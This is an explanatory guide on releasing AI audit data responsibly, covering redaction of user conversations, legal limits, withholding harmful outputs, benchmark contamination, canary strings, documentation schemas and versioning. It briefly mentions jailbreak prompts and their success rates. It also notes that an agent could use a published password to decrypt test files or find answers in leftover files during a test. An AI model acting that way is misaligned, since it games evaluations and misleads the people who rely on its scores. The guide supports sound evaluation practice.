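An auditor may have good reasons to withhold some text even when every contract lets her release it. A conversation may expose somebody's private life, an answer may help a reader do harm, and a test question may become less useful once it is published. But readers can't check what she removes, so she should remove only as much as these reasons require.

### Personal data in WildChat

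Prompts that auditors write themselves rarely contain private facts, but conversations with real users often do. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than a million such conversations, gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models on a public website between April 2023 and May 2024. Visitors needed no account, but they first had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use, share and keep their data. A second window then asked them to confirm that the researchers could publish it.

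Most collections have weaker consent than WildChat. *sharetrawl*, for example, contains 244,484 conversations from public share links, and someone who posts a link for a colleague hasn't agreed to appear in a research dataset. Even in WildChat, some users pasted in other people's emails and messages, which their own consent doesn't cover.

Before release, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten of the dataset's 68 languages. They also replaced each user's IP address with a *hash*, a string computed from it, and published the user's country and state. They wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual.

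Later studies make that hard to believe. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran another detector on a sample of 5,000 English conversations and found possible identifiers in over 70% of the queries. That figure overstates how much personal information was exposed, because most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many WildChat users were writing fiction. Email and postal addresses were much rarer, but when the team checked them by hand, almost all had been correctly detected and many belonged to real people. The team also found a passport number and access keys for online services that appeared to work. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive topics that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

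*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the team notified WildChat's maintainers, who removed more data. The maintainers have since removed users who asked to be removed. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) requires readers to fetch the conversations from the official dataset, so that conversations deleted there remain unavailable.

The hashes create a different problem by letting a reader connect conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) combined them with country and state to find conversations that may share a user. One conversation might mention a town and another a job. Researchers used *WildVis* (2024), a search tool for chat logs, to find a particular journalist's conversation from a quotation, and several visa-related entries with personal information from one IP address. An auditor who doesn't need to follow users over time should give each conversation a random identifier instead.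 A plain hash of an IP address is also weak protection, because IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses and a computer can hash them all.

### Why removing names is not enough

A person's work, location and history can identify them even if their name is removed. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, using ordinary AI models with web search. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes another attempt to identify the scientists, using 33 of their interviews, but the researchers were unsure how many matches were right because they had no list of true identities.

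Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose names they knew, so they could check the systems' answers. The best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of these. Wen and Li then masked the names in a sample of interviews that the systems could solve, and at least one system still solved 85.3% of them. Those rates overstate the risk to the average chatbot user, because Wen and Li chose people who had posted about themselves and had their own web pages. The 3.4% comes from a real release and is probably a better guide, though it leaves out any true matches that the researchers couldn't verify.

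A reader who can't identify a user may still learn things the user didn't choose to reveal. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, religion or similar traits, then had a model guess each user's country, gender and age group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Place names may have made country easier to guess, since the methods section describes filtering out self-descriptions but not place names. The model also mistook half of the women for men, and wrong guesses can harm users too if somebody acts on them.

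*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that its detector can miss identifiers and advises against relying on it alone. The auditor should also have a person read each conversation and ask whether a relative or colleague would recognise the user. If so, and if removing the identifying details would leave nothing worth checking, she should restrict access to the text.

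Redaction can make an answer impossible to grade. If a user asks whether she can vote in Ohio after moving from Kentucky for a job at a named hospital, the auditor can hide the hospital but has to keep the states, because the answer depends on them. Numbered placeholders such as "[PERSON 1]" let readers tell people apart without seeing their names.

### What data protection law asks of a publisher

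The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who could be identified, directly or indirectly. Under Recital 26, publishers should consider every means of identification that people are reasonably likely to use. Cheap AI search has made identification easier, so a text that seemed anonymous in 2023 may not be anonymous now. If a publisher replaces names with codes but can still reverse the codes, the GDPR normally still applies to that publisher's handling of the data.

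Publishers of personal data need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to the people concerned. They must tell those people how they are using the data, publish no more than their purpose requires, and deal with deletion requests. Stricter conditions, such as explicit consent, apply to data about health, religion, sex life and political opinions, the last of which are likely to appear in conversations about an election. The law gives researchers some exemptions, but these require safeguards and vary between countries.

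The United States has no general equivalent. Its health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier that hospitals and insurers can remove to make records shareable. Most auditors are not subject to those rules, and the studies above suggest that removing everything on such a list would not make a conversation anonymous. An auditor who plans to publish real users' conversations should talk to a data protection officer or lawyer, and to an ethics board if she has one, before she collects them.

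### Harmful content

An audit of a model's safeguards may produce the text that the safeguards should have prevented. The danger of that text depends on how much it adds to what a reader could already find or write. A crude insult adds nothing, while working code for breaking into a particular website might add a lot.

Automatic filters don't measure whether a text should be withheld. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on WildChat. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, and a manual check showed that most of the messages flagged by only one were toxic. A publisher who used only OpenAI's classifier would have missed about 42% of the messages flagged by at least one. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier did flag, 88.5% were sexual, and a content warning may be enough for many of those. Some text is illegal to distribute whatever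 its research value, and the publisher has to remove it.

There is little evidence on whether published audits have helped anyone cause harm, so auditors have to judge case by case. Zhao and colleagues printed one *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions, and offered the rest to people who could show they needed them for safety research. Withholding the rest probably did little to prevent misuse, because many of the jailbreaks in their WildChat dataset were exact copies of prompts already circulating online. A false notice about polling dates is easy to write, but a polished one with real locations is ready to use, so an auditor might withhold it until after the election.

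Withholding harmful answers removes the evidence for a safety audit's most serious findings. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the response, and reported success rates of up to 71%. Without the responses, a reader can't tell whether the model complied or repeated offensive words while refusing.

An auditor can avoid some of these decisions by choosing her prompts carefully. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested refusals with 35 prompts from a standard set of harmful requests. He left out chemical and biological weapons, so he had no answers on those subjects to withhold.

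### Contamination

Developers train models on text from the web, so publishing test questions and answers can make the test less reliable for later models, which may score well because the answers were in their training data. This is a problem for rerunning the test on newer models, but it doesn't affect the outputs already in the archive, which were recorded before publication.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. The reworded questions also got past filters that look for shared runs of words. But keeping the questions private prevents only the most direct kind of contamination. The model's training data may still include the document a question was based on, the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict, or many questions with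 the same pattern. During the test, the model may also find the answers with a search tool or in leftover files.

Whether this matters depends on what the test measures. If a model knows Ohio's registration deadline because it was trained on the state's website, that is a good result for an audit of voter information. If it gives the right deadline only when asked in the auditor's exact wording, the audit overstates how well the model serves voters.

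The OpenEval team replies to the objection in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. A public list of questions lets developers filter them out of training data, and published answers help outsiders investigate suspicious scores. For questions that need more protection, the team proposes three measures:

- Held-out items. The auditor keeps some questions private and compares later models' results on the private and public ones, allowing for differences in difficulty.
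- Verified access. Researchers register and accept conditions before they see the questions.
- An embargo. The auditor publishes the questions after a fixed period, such as one round of testing.

The reply is strongest on past results, because nobody can investigate them without the records. Filtering is weaker protection, because it depends on developers who may benefit from skipping it, and it can miss reworded copies. The team acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well its safeguards work. Held-out questions also stop being private if the auditor sends them to a provider that keeps customers' prompts for training, so she has to check the provider's data policy first.

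### Canary strings and encrypted files

A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that a publisher adds to every test file. Developers can search for the string and exclude any file that contains it from their training data. If a model reproduces the string, it was probably trained on those files.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has a 28-character canary. Its maintainers look for an exact copy in a model's output, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, then for near matches. To score similarity, they count the fewest single-character changes that would turn a piece of the output into the canary, divide by the length of the longer string, and subtract the result from 1. One wrong character gives 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96.

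The maintainers put the same canary in their public files and their private questions. If a model reproduces the canary and its developer never had access to the public files, the maintainers conclude that the private questions leaked. This is weak evidence, because an outsider can hardly prove what a developer's web crawler collected. A separate, unpublished canary for the private questions would make the conclusion much safer.

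Publishers can also release the text in an encrypted archive with the password next to it. People can open the file, but a program that gathers text for training will normally collect only meaningless characters. The protection ends if someone posts a decrypted copy. An AI agent that can browse the web and run code could also use the password to open the file during a test.

There is little direct evidence that either method works. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark whose files carry a canary, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, so a canary doesn't guarantee that developers will filter out the files that carry it. Both methods take so little effort that they are still worth using, but an auditor who needs uncontaminated questions next year should keep some private.

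### Five levels of access

| What the auditor releases | What readers can check | What they have to trust | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Labels, counts, the scoring rule and missed cases | That the archive is complete | Her own prompts and ordinary answers |
| Redacted text | Most labels and all counts | Labels that depend on the missing words | A few names or dangerous lines |
| Text on request | Everything, if she grants them access | The labels, if she doesn't | Donated conversations, detailed harmful answers |
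| Labels and scores only | Counts and statistics | Whether each label is right | Text that a contract or a person's refusal keeps private |
| Checksums only | Whether a text they see later is the original | Everything else | Questions under embargo |

A checksum can reveal a short text, because a reader can compute the checksums of likely answers and look for a match. The auditor should add a long random string to each text before computing its checksum, and store that string with the withheld text.

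Kaplan's October 2026 study combines several of these levels. He trained two open-weight models on harmful advice and measured how their behaviour changed. He released his code and the score and label for every reply, and researchers can request most of the replies under a research-use agreement. He withholds the replies to one set of medical questions altogether, because readers could use them to reconstruct questions from datasets that he doesn't redistribute.

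Anyone can recompute Kaplan's results from the public labels, but checking his hardest scoring decision requires the replies themselves. Human and AI reviewers disagreed about how to classify replies that took no position, and some of his results on whether models accept human oversight depend on his classification. Researchers can request these replies and classify them again. Nobody outside the project can do this for the withheld medical replies, even though Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

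Xu and Chen (2026) release much less in *What Does a Harness Repair?* They studied whether automatic changes to a harness improve small models, starting with one trained on the biology of ageing. They published their research plans, summary results and checksums, but will not release the run logs, which contain test questions and model outputs. Readers can confirm that a published plan matches its checksum, but for the first three of the four studies they have to trust the dates, because only a private repository recorded them.

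The missing logs matter because inspecting the inputs helped expose an error early in the project. The first experiment seemed to show an improvement, and a second run appeared to confirm it. Audits then found that in both runs the program had sent the model the correct answers along with the questions. Readers of the new studies can't inspect the inputs in the same way.

Xu and Chen had good reason to withhold some of this text. Manifold Markets, for instance, let them use its questions on condition that they didn't republish them. But other questions came from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, which are already public under the MIT licence. Releasing the logs for those two tests would have let readers check part of the work while exposing few new questions.

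### A decision procedure

The auditor can apply these steps to each record:

1. Check whether the law, the person's consent and any contract allow her to publish the text. If not, publish the label if she can, with a checksum.
2. Look for real people, including those who are recognisable from details. Keep what officials do in their public role. For private people, replace the details, or restrict access if that isn't enough.
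3. Ask whether the text would help a reader do serious harm in a way that an ordinary search would not. If so, remove the dangerous part and keep the rest.
4. Ask whether she or anyone else needs the question for a future test. If so, hold it back until a stated date.
5. Record what she removed and why, and recompute the findings from the public part to see what changes.

The table applies the steps to five invented records. The third is a conversation that a volunteer donated, and the other four come from the election audit.

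| Record | Decision | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| An answer gives Ohio's registration deadline and an election office's public phone number | Publish in full | Nothing |
| An answer falsely accuses a named poll worker of fraud | Replace the name, town and date with placeholders | They can't look up the accusation, so she adds a note on how she checked it |
| The only vet on a small island describes her illness and asks about postal voting | Offer the text on request if she agreed to that; publish the label | They can't check the label without access |
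| An answer contains working code for attacking a voter registration website | Warn the website's operator; withhold the code and publish the rest | They can't test whether the code works |
| A question is part of next year's audit | Publish labels and checksums now, and the text on a fixed date | They can't check the labels until then |

### Counting the removals

Readers can judge whether removals bias a result only if they know how many there were, why the auditor made them and which results they affected. She should list each removal by record identifier, with the reason, the date, the label and what remains public, and then publish the totals. In this example, she withheld or redacted text in 360 of her 6,000 responses:

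| Reason | Model A | Model B | Model C | Refusals | Answers | Still public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question held for next year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 255 | Label, checksum |
| Private person | 10 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 35 | Label, redacted text |
| Dangerous instructions | 3 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 24 | Label, remaining text, checksum |
| Whole record deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The auditor chose the held-out questions at random, so withholding them should cause little bias. But the 24 outputs withheld for dangerous instructions are all answers rather than refusals, and 15 came from model B, so anyone who reads only the public text will get too good an impression of that model. The labels keep the refusal counts correct. An independent reader could examine the 24 originals, and the auditor could publish how often that reader agreed with her.

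Deleting whole records would be worse. If a model refuses 40 of 100 risky requests and the auditor deletes 50 of the 60 answers, the refusal rate in the archive is 80%, when the true rate is 40%. If she publishes the number of deleted records, readers can at least work out the possible range. With N original responses, m deletions and r refusals among the records that remain, the true rate lies between r/N and (r + m)/N. In this example the range is 40% to 90%, which is too wide to be useful. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 of 1,054,528 conversations for a separate test and published the number and the reason. They held back only 1.4% of the total, so the omission can't have changed any overall percentage by more than about 1.4 points.

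An archive of conversations should also report how many IP addresses and how many conversations it removed, because the two counts can differ widely. One filtering step in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed only 3,099 hashed IP addresses but about 677,000 conversations, or some 218 per address.

The list should also include anything the auditor discarded before preparing the archive. In his main experiments with reasoning switched on, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change he was trying to measure. He reports the practice as a limitation, but a reader would also need the number of discarded replies for each model and question to estimate its effect.

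## Documenting the dataset

An outsider needs several documents, including the list of removals, to use the archive without contacting the auditor. A researcher may ask why the auditor chose these 400 prompts, a program has to find the column that holds the labels, and a journalist wants to know whether the refusal rate is safe to quote. A *datasheet* explains in prose why and how the auditor made the data. Machine-readable *metadata* describes the files, and a *schema* defines the fields in each run record and answer record and what they may contain. Some collections also include a generated summary for people who don't open the files.

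### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. They list questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance, and recommend reading them all before collecting any data. One question is whether the creator kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version. An auditor has to consider this before her harness discards the raw answers.

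In "Datasheets for Datasets," Gebru and colleagues advise against having software fill in a datasheet, because its questions are meant to make people reflect on their choices. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever, objects that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have never caught on widely. For an audit, it makes sense to have the software that runs the prompts record the settings, since it can copy 6,000 temperature values without a mistake, and to have the auditor write down the reasons for her choices, such as why she left out questions about local elections.

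A datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. If an auditor writes that she sent every prompt five times, a reader still has to count the records to check this.

Two later templates add questions that suit audits. *Data Cards* (2022) has separate fields for the collected data that the creator kept and the data that she excluded. It also has a field for collection dates, but only by month, which is too coarse for a model that a provider can replace on any day. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a guide for documenting data from online platforms, includes a question about whether anyone could easily repeat the collection with current access. For a hosted model, the answer becomes no once the provider shuts the model down, so the auditor should date her answer.

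### Croissant

Prose is of little use to a search engine or a program that loads data. Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset to software, and Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, divide it into four layers:

- The metadata layer has the dataset's name, description, licence and version.
- The resource layer lists the files, with a checksum for each.
- The structure layer shows which fields the files contain and where to find them.
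- The semantic layer explains what the fields mean, for example that one is a label or that some rows are for testing.

In this shortened excerpt for the election audit, the first part identifies a file and the second tells a program that the labels are in its `label` column:

```json
{
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "labels-file",
    "contentUrl": "labels.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
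    "sha256": "3f9a...c07e"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "labels",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "labels/label",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "labels-file" },
        "extract": { "column": "label" }
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

Most people don't have to write Croissant metadata by hand. By 2024, the dataset sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML together described more than 400,000 datasets in the format, and Google's dataset search could filter for it. There is also a form-based editor. Akhtar and colleagues found the format readable and complete in a small trial, but all nine testers came from Croissant's own development community, so the trial is weak evidence about how outsiders would manage.

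MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the Croissant format, released version 1.1 of its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) on 29 January 2026. According to MLCommons (2026), this version adds machine-readable descriptions of where data came from and the conditions on its use. These descriptions could help an archive with several licences, if the programs that read the file act on those conditions.

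### Every Eval Ever

Croissant can tell a program that a column called `temperature` contains numbers, but its core vocabulary is about datasets, not test runs. Batzner and colleagues designed the Every Eval Ever schema to record who tested which model, under what settings, and what the score means. Each record covers one run of one model and has five blocks:

| Block | What it records | Entry for one model in the election audit |
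|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether they are independent of the developer, and whether the result comes from a run or from a published page | The auditor's own run, independent of the developer |
| Model | Developer, model name, and the hosting platform or local software | Example-large, through Example Host's API |
| Configuration | Temperature, output limit and other settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 2,000 tokens |
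| Results | Each score with its scale, its uncertainty, and whether lower is better | Refusal rate 0.15, standard error 0.016 |
| Individual answers (optional) | A link to a companion file, with its checksum and number of rows | 2,000 answers |

The companion file, whose name ends in `_samples.jsonl`, has one record per line with the prompt, the output, the score and any reference answer. A single answer goes in the `output` field. For a conversation or an agent's work, the file has the whole list of messages, including tool calls. Each record can also include a hash of the question and its reference answer, which lets users match the same question across collections that number it differently.

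Batzner and colleagues give every run a new random identifier. If they built the identifier from the model, test and settings instead, two runs that differed only in some unrecorded way would look like the same run. With random identifiers, both of the conflicting scores for LLaMA 65B can stay in the collection. However, a result copied from two websites may appear twice, and whoever analyses the data has to find the duplicates.

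A contributor who doesn't know a setting leaves the field out or marks it as unknown, and the software should not fill in a default. A later reader would treat a guessed temperature of 0 as a fact. For example, a record of Stanford's HELM results for GPT-4o has "unknown" for both the platform and the harness version. Allowing unknown values also lets the collection accept old results that a stricter schema would reject.

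A record must include its creation date, but the test date is optional. This is unfortunate for audits because a valid record may not show whether the test took place before or after a model changed.

Converters translate the logs of three common harnesses into the schema: HELM, lm-eval-harness, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. Volunteers have added more converters for public leaderboards. A converter can produce the companion file only if the harness saved the individual answers. Users of lm-eval-harness also have to request those answers during conversion. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and have the right type.

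The schema suits tests with right answers better than audits of refusals. Each answer's record has a field for whether it was correct, and every score must specify whether higher or lower is better. Refusing to explain voter registration is a failure, but most people would want a model to refuse to write a false notice about polling dates. An auditor who tests both should report two refusal rates, one where lower is better and one where higher is better. The schema's notes also say that refusals can go in the `error` field, along with timeouts, which would be the wrong place for them in such an audit.

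### OpenEval

OpenEval starts from the question instead of the run. Its schema has three levels:

- An *item* is one question, with its source, the version of the test it came from, and any reference answers.
- A *response* is one model's answer to that item, with the model's configuration and the input it received.
- A *score* is one judgement of that response. A response can have several, so a phrase rule and a human reader can each label it.

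Each response's identifier begins with its item's identifier, so anyone can add a new model's responses without rearranging the old ones.

The schema stores the original question separately from the adapted input the model received. Suppose the original is "When is the registration deadline in Ohio?" One auditor adds "Answer in one sentence", and another adds three solved examples. With only the finished prompts, a program would treat these as two different questions. Storing the original as well lets readers find every answer to the Ohio question, then compare the adapted inputs to check whether the added text made a difference.

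According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, OpenEval has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, or about 67 responses per item. If every model had answered every item once, there would be about 71 million responses, so at least 85% of the possible combinations are missing. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. A user who wants to compare two models first has to check which items both answered.

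The OpenEval team argues that publishing at this level is affordable because the models' answers already exist. The evaluator has to convert, check and upload them, but doesn't have to run the models again. This argument is convincing for a single audit, but maintaining a shared collection for years costs more, and the team acknowledges that this will need lasting funding.

The five kinds of documentation overlap, but none of them replaces the others:

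| Documentation | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reasons for choices, origin of the prompts, intended uses, known faults | The settings of each call, and anything a program could check |
| Croissant | Files, checksums, licences, columns | How the auditor ran the test |
| Every Eval Ever | Who ran each test, the model, settings and scores; answers if somebody saved them | Why she chose the prompts; the answers behind most published averages |
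| OpenEval | Questions, adapted inputs, answers and every score | Results for which only an average survives |
| Evaluation Cards | Gaps in reports and conflicts between them, in plain language | Whether the test was well designed |

### How much evaluators leave out

By May 2026, the Every Eval Ever collection had about 230,000 rows, each with one model's result on one test. The platform was missing from more than 98% of rows (80.6% were blank and another 18.4% were marked "unknown"). Batzner and colleagues also give a reporting rate of 27% for the platform, which they got by averaging in a different way.

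Suppose one format has 900 results and never names the platform, while another has 100 results and names it for 80. There are two valid ways to average the rate at which the platform is named. A *row average* counts every result equally, which gives 80 / 1,000 = 8%, the chance that a result picked at random names the platform. A *format average* calculates the rate for each format and then counts every format equally, which gives (0% + 80%) / 2 = 40% and describes the practice of a typical format.

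The averages differ so much in the real collection because most of its rows come from one source. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Only 2,383 rows in the whole collection include the platform's name, so nearly all of alphaXiv's 162,616 rows must lack it. In the format average, the maximum answer length is recorded 23% of the time, no more often than the temperature, but every result includes the model's name.

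IBM Research uses both kinds of average in one sentence, reporting that model providers name the platform 2% of the time and disclose settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. By format average, providers report the platform slightly more often than temperature, but a reader of that sentence would conclude that they report temperature about ten times as often as the platform.

Both averages probably make evaluators look more careless than they are. Research papers aren't written for machines to read, and the temperature may be in an appendix that never reached the collection. A blank means that a user of the collection can't find the detail there, but the original evaluator may still have disclosed it.

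### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards is a website that points out gaps in the record behind a score, which readers might otherwise miss. It combines the results in Every Eval Ever with information about the models and with test descriptions that another program generates from papers and dataset pages. It then computes four signals, covering reproducibility, completeness, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree.

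The reproducibility signal checks whether a result includes the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For agents it also requires the harness, the plan for the evaluation and the limits on it. The formula is

gap(r) = 1 − ∏ p(f, r)

where p(f, r) is 1 if result r has field f and 0 if it doesn't, and the product runs over all the required fields. One missing field makes the product 0 and the gap 1. A result with a temperature but no output limit therefore gets the same flag as a result with neither, although the site lists which fields are missing.

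The EvalEval Coalition checked 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric for required settings, and 96.5% were missing at least one. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' results included none of the required settings, while the outsiders' results included 16.6% on average.

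The completeness signal describes the test, not the individual result. It covers 28 fields, such as the test's purpose, limitations and scoring method:

C(b) = (1/28) × Σ s(f, b)

Here s(f, b) is the score of field f for test b. Most fields score 1 if filled in and 0 if not, but a field with several parts scores the fraction of those parts that are filled in. If a test has 20 of the 28 fields complete and two of the four parts of another, its completeness is 20.5 / 28, or 73%.

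The median score across 635 tests was 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. Much of the shortfall comes from gaps in the website's coverage rather than from the people who design tests. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a generated description, which supplies many of the fields. Among the tests with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. A low score may therefore mean only that the program hasn't yet processed a well-written paper. A perfect score is impossible for now because two of the 28 fields are empty for every test.

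A benchmark can do well on one of the two signals and poorly on the other. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 fields, but 4,975 of its 5,079 reported results (98%) lack at least one setting needed to rerun them.

The website also has to match different spellings of the same test's name, such as "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro". In a sample the Coalition checked, 98.3% of matches were correct for models, 86.7% for metrics and 77.4% for tests. Since more than a fifth of the test matches were wrong, a reader who sees a surprising conflict between two scores should first check that both come from the same test.

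### What a filled-in field proves

A result that reports a temperature and an output limit gets no reproducibility flag, even if it lacks the snapshot name, the system prompt and the prompts themselves, without which nobody could rerun it. The Coalition is open about the limits of the signal, which also doesn't cover the seed or the hardware. But the website's summary for non-specialists words the flag as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Neither setting is a prompt, so an auditor who published every prompt but forgot the output limit would still get this warning.

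The flag can also be a false alarm. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting, but the temperature field in Every Eval Ever accepts only numbers. An auditor who wants to write "not accepted" has to put it elsewhere, and Evaluation Cards would then presumably report a gap she can't fill.

A filled-in field can be wrong, too. The validator accepts a temperature of 0.7 whether or not the harness sent it. Converters also fill some fields with guesses or substitutes. If HELM's logs don't show when a request took place, its converter records the time of the conversion as the time of the test. If the converter for lm-eval-harness finds no numerical score for an answer, it records a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect, which makes unscored answers look the same as wrong ones despite the schema's rule about unknown values.

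Developers are under some pressure to fill in fields for the sake of the signals. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* encourages them to document the run details "that raise your signals". This is good advice, within limits, since documenting more settings is better than documenting fewer. But the Coalition also warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, so the site gives no grades.

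A trial by another person is much better evidence that the documentation is complete than a website's report. The auditor can give the public files to a colleague who took no part in the audit and ask him to recompute the main table without help. This may take an afternoon, and it exposes missing files and unexplained columns. The colleague can then try to resend 20 of the prompts using only the documentation. If he has to ask which system prompt the auditor used, the documentation has a gap. The auditor should arrange this trial before publication, while the models are still available and she still remembers the answers.

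### A datasheet for the election audit

The invented datasheet below covers the audit of 400 prompts. It is much shorter than the list of questions by Gebru and colleagues, who expect people to skip any questions that don't apply.

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how often three models refuse election questions through their APIs. |
| Prompt origin | 150 questions come from a question-and-answer site, and `prompts.csv` has a link to each. I wrote the other 250 in October 2026. |
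| Sampling | I drew the 150 at random from 2,310 questions with the tag "voting". My own 250 are four questions about each of the 50 states, plus 50 risky requests, such as false notices about polling dates. The set does not represent what voters usually ask. |
| Collection window | 12 November 2026, 14:00 to 22:45 UTC, in random order. The main run missed 40 answers. I collected them after 22:20 and marked them "late". |
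| Models and settings | Three models, five answers per prompt, 6,000 answers in total. No system prompt and no web search. Temperature 1.0 for models A and B. Model C does not accept a temperature. |
| Scorer | Two colleagues applied the written rule in `refusal-rule-2.md` from 14 to 20 November. They could not see which model had written an answer. |
| Label agreement | Each colleague labelled 3,300 answers, including the same random 600. They agreed on 582 of the 600 (97%, Cohen's kappa 0.88). I decided the other 18, and both original labels are in the file. |
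| Exclusions | I changed the refusal rule after the pilot, so the results leave out the pilot's 300 answers. I withheld or redacted text in 360 of the 6,000 responses and list them in `removals.csv`. |
| Intended uses | Recounting refusals, trying another scoring rule, comparing with a later rerun. Do not use the data to estimate how often voters meet refusals or to describe the companies' apps. |
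| Known faults | The 200 state questions use only four wordings, so one badly worded question affects 50 prompts. Model C ran at its default temperature, which I don't know. The rule counts a partial refusal as an answer. |
| Repeating the collection | Possible on 1 December 2026, when all three models were still available. |

The sampling entry helps readers avoid misinterpreting an overall refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 400 prompts, or 15%. It might have refused 40 of the 50 risky requests (80%) and 20 of the other 350 (5.7%). A headline saying that the model refuses 15% of election questions would then badly mislead someone who only wants to know where to vote.

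The agreement entry has two numbers because 97% is less impressive than it looks. Most answers aren't refusals, so two careless people who label almost everything "answer" will also agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. One colleague labelled 91 of the 600 answers as refusals and the other labelled 89. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 74.5% of the answers, so κ = (0.970 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

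Her two colleagues therefore applied the rule consistently, but this does not show that the rule is a good one. A reader who thinks a partial refusal should count as a refusal will disagree with some of the labels that both colleagues chose.

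## Depositing, numbering and correcting versions

If enough readers object to how the auditor counted partial refusals, she may change the rule and relabel all 6,000 answers. This will change the refusal rate, and anyone who quoted the old rate will need the labels behind it. She therefore has to keep old files available to readers, number each release and explain what changed.

### Five things that need a version

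| Part | How to identify the version | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot name or revision, with the date of each call | The provider updates or replaces it |
| Prompts | Version number and checksum of the prompt file | The auditor corrects or adds a question |
| Outputs | Version number and checksum of the output file | She collects more answers or removes some |
| Scorer and labels | Version of the rule, name of any scoring model, version of the label file | She rewrites the rule or corrects a label |
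| Analysis code | The exact commit | She fixes a calculation |

These parts change at different times, so readers can't tell from a single version number for the whole audit which part is new. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, describes a case where only the scorer changed. A small Qwen model answered 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The software used for the test, lm-eval-harness, has two rules for finding the final answer in a response. The strict rule requires a number straight after four hash signs, but the model often wrote "#### $18", and the rule rejected the dollar sign. It found no valid answer in 617 of the 1,000 responses, and the model's accuracy was 23.2%. Under the more flexible rule, accuracy on the same responses was 56.6%.

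In a separate comparison, the strict rule rejected an answer that the flexible rule had marked correct on 91 of 200 questions (45.5%). Replacing the model with a compressed copy changed whether the answer was correct on an average of only 28.7% of those questions. A reader who found the strict and flexible scores without the scorer's version could easily think the model had changed.

### Where to deposit

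The auditor can choose between repositories built for preservation and sites built for daily work. Zenodo is a free repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Dataverse is software that universities and other institutions use to run their own repositories. For daily work, Hugging Face hosts datasets and models, and GitHub hosts code.

| Place | Promise about permanence | What the owner can do later | DOIs |
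|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | CERN intends to keep files for the lifetime of the repository | Publish a new version; withdrawal is exceptional and leaves a notice | One for each version and one for all versions |
| Dataverse | Depends on the institution that runs the repository | Publish a new version; a withdrawn dataset leaves a notice | Usually one for the dataset, with the version number in the citation |
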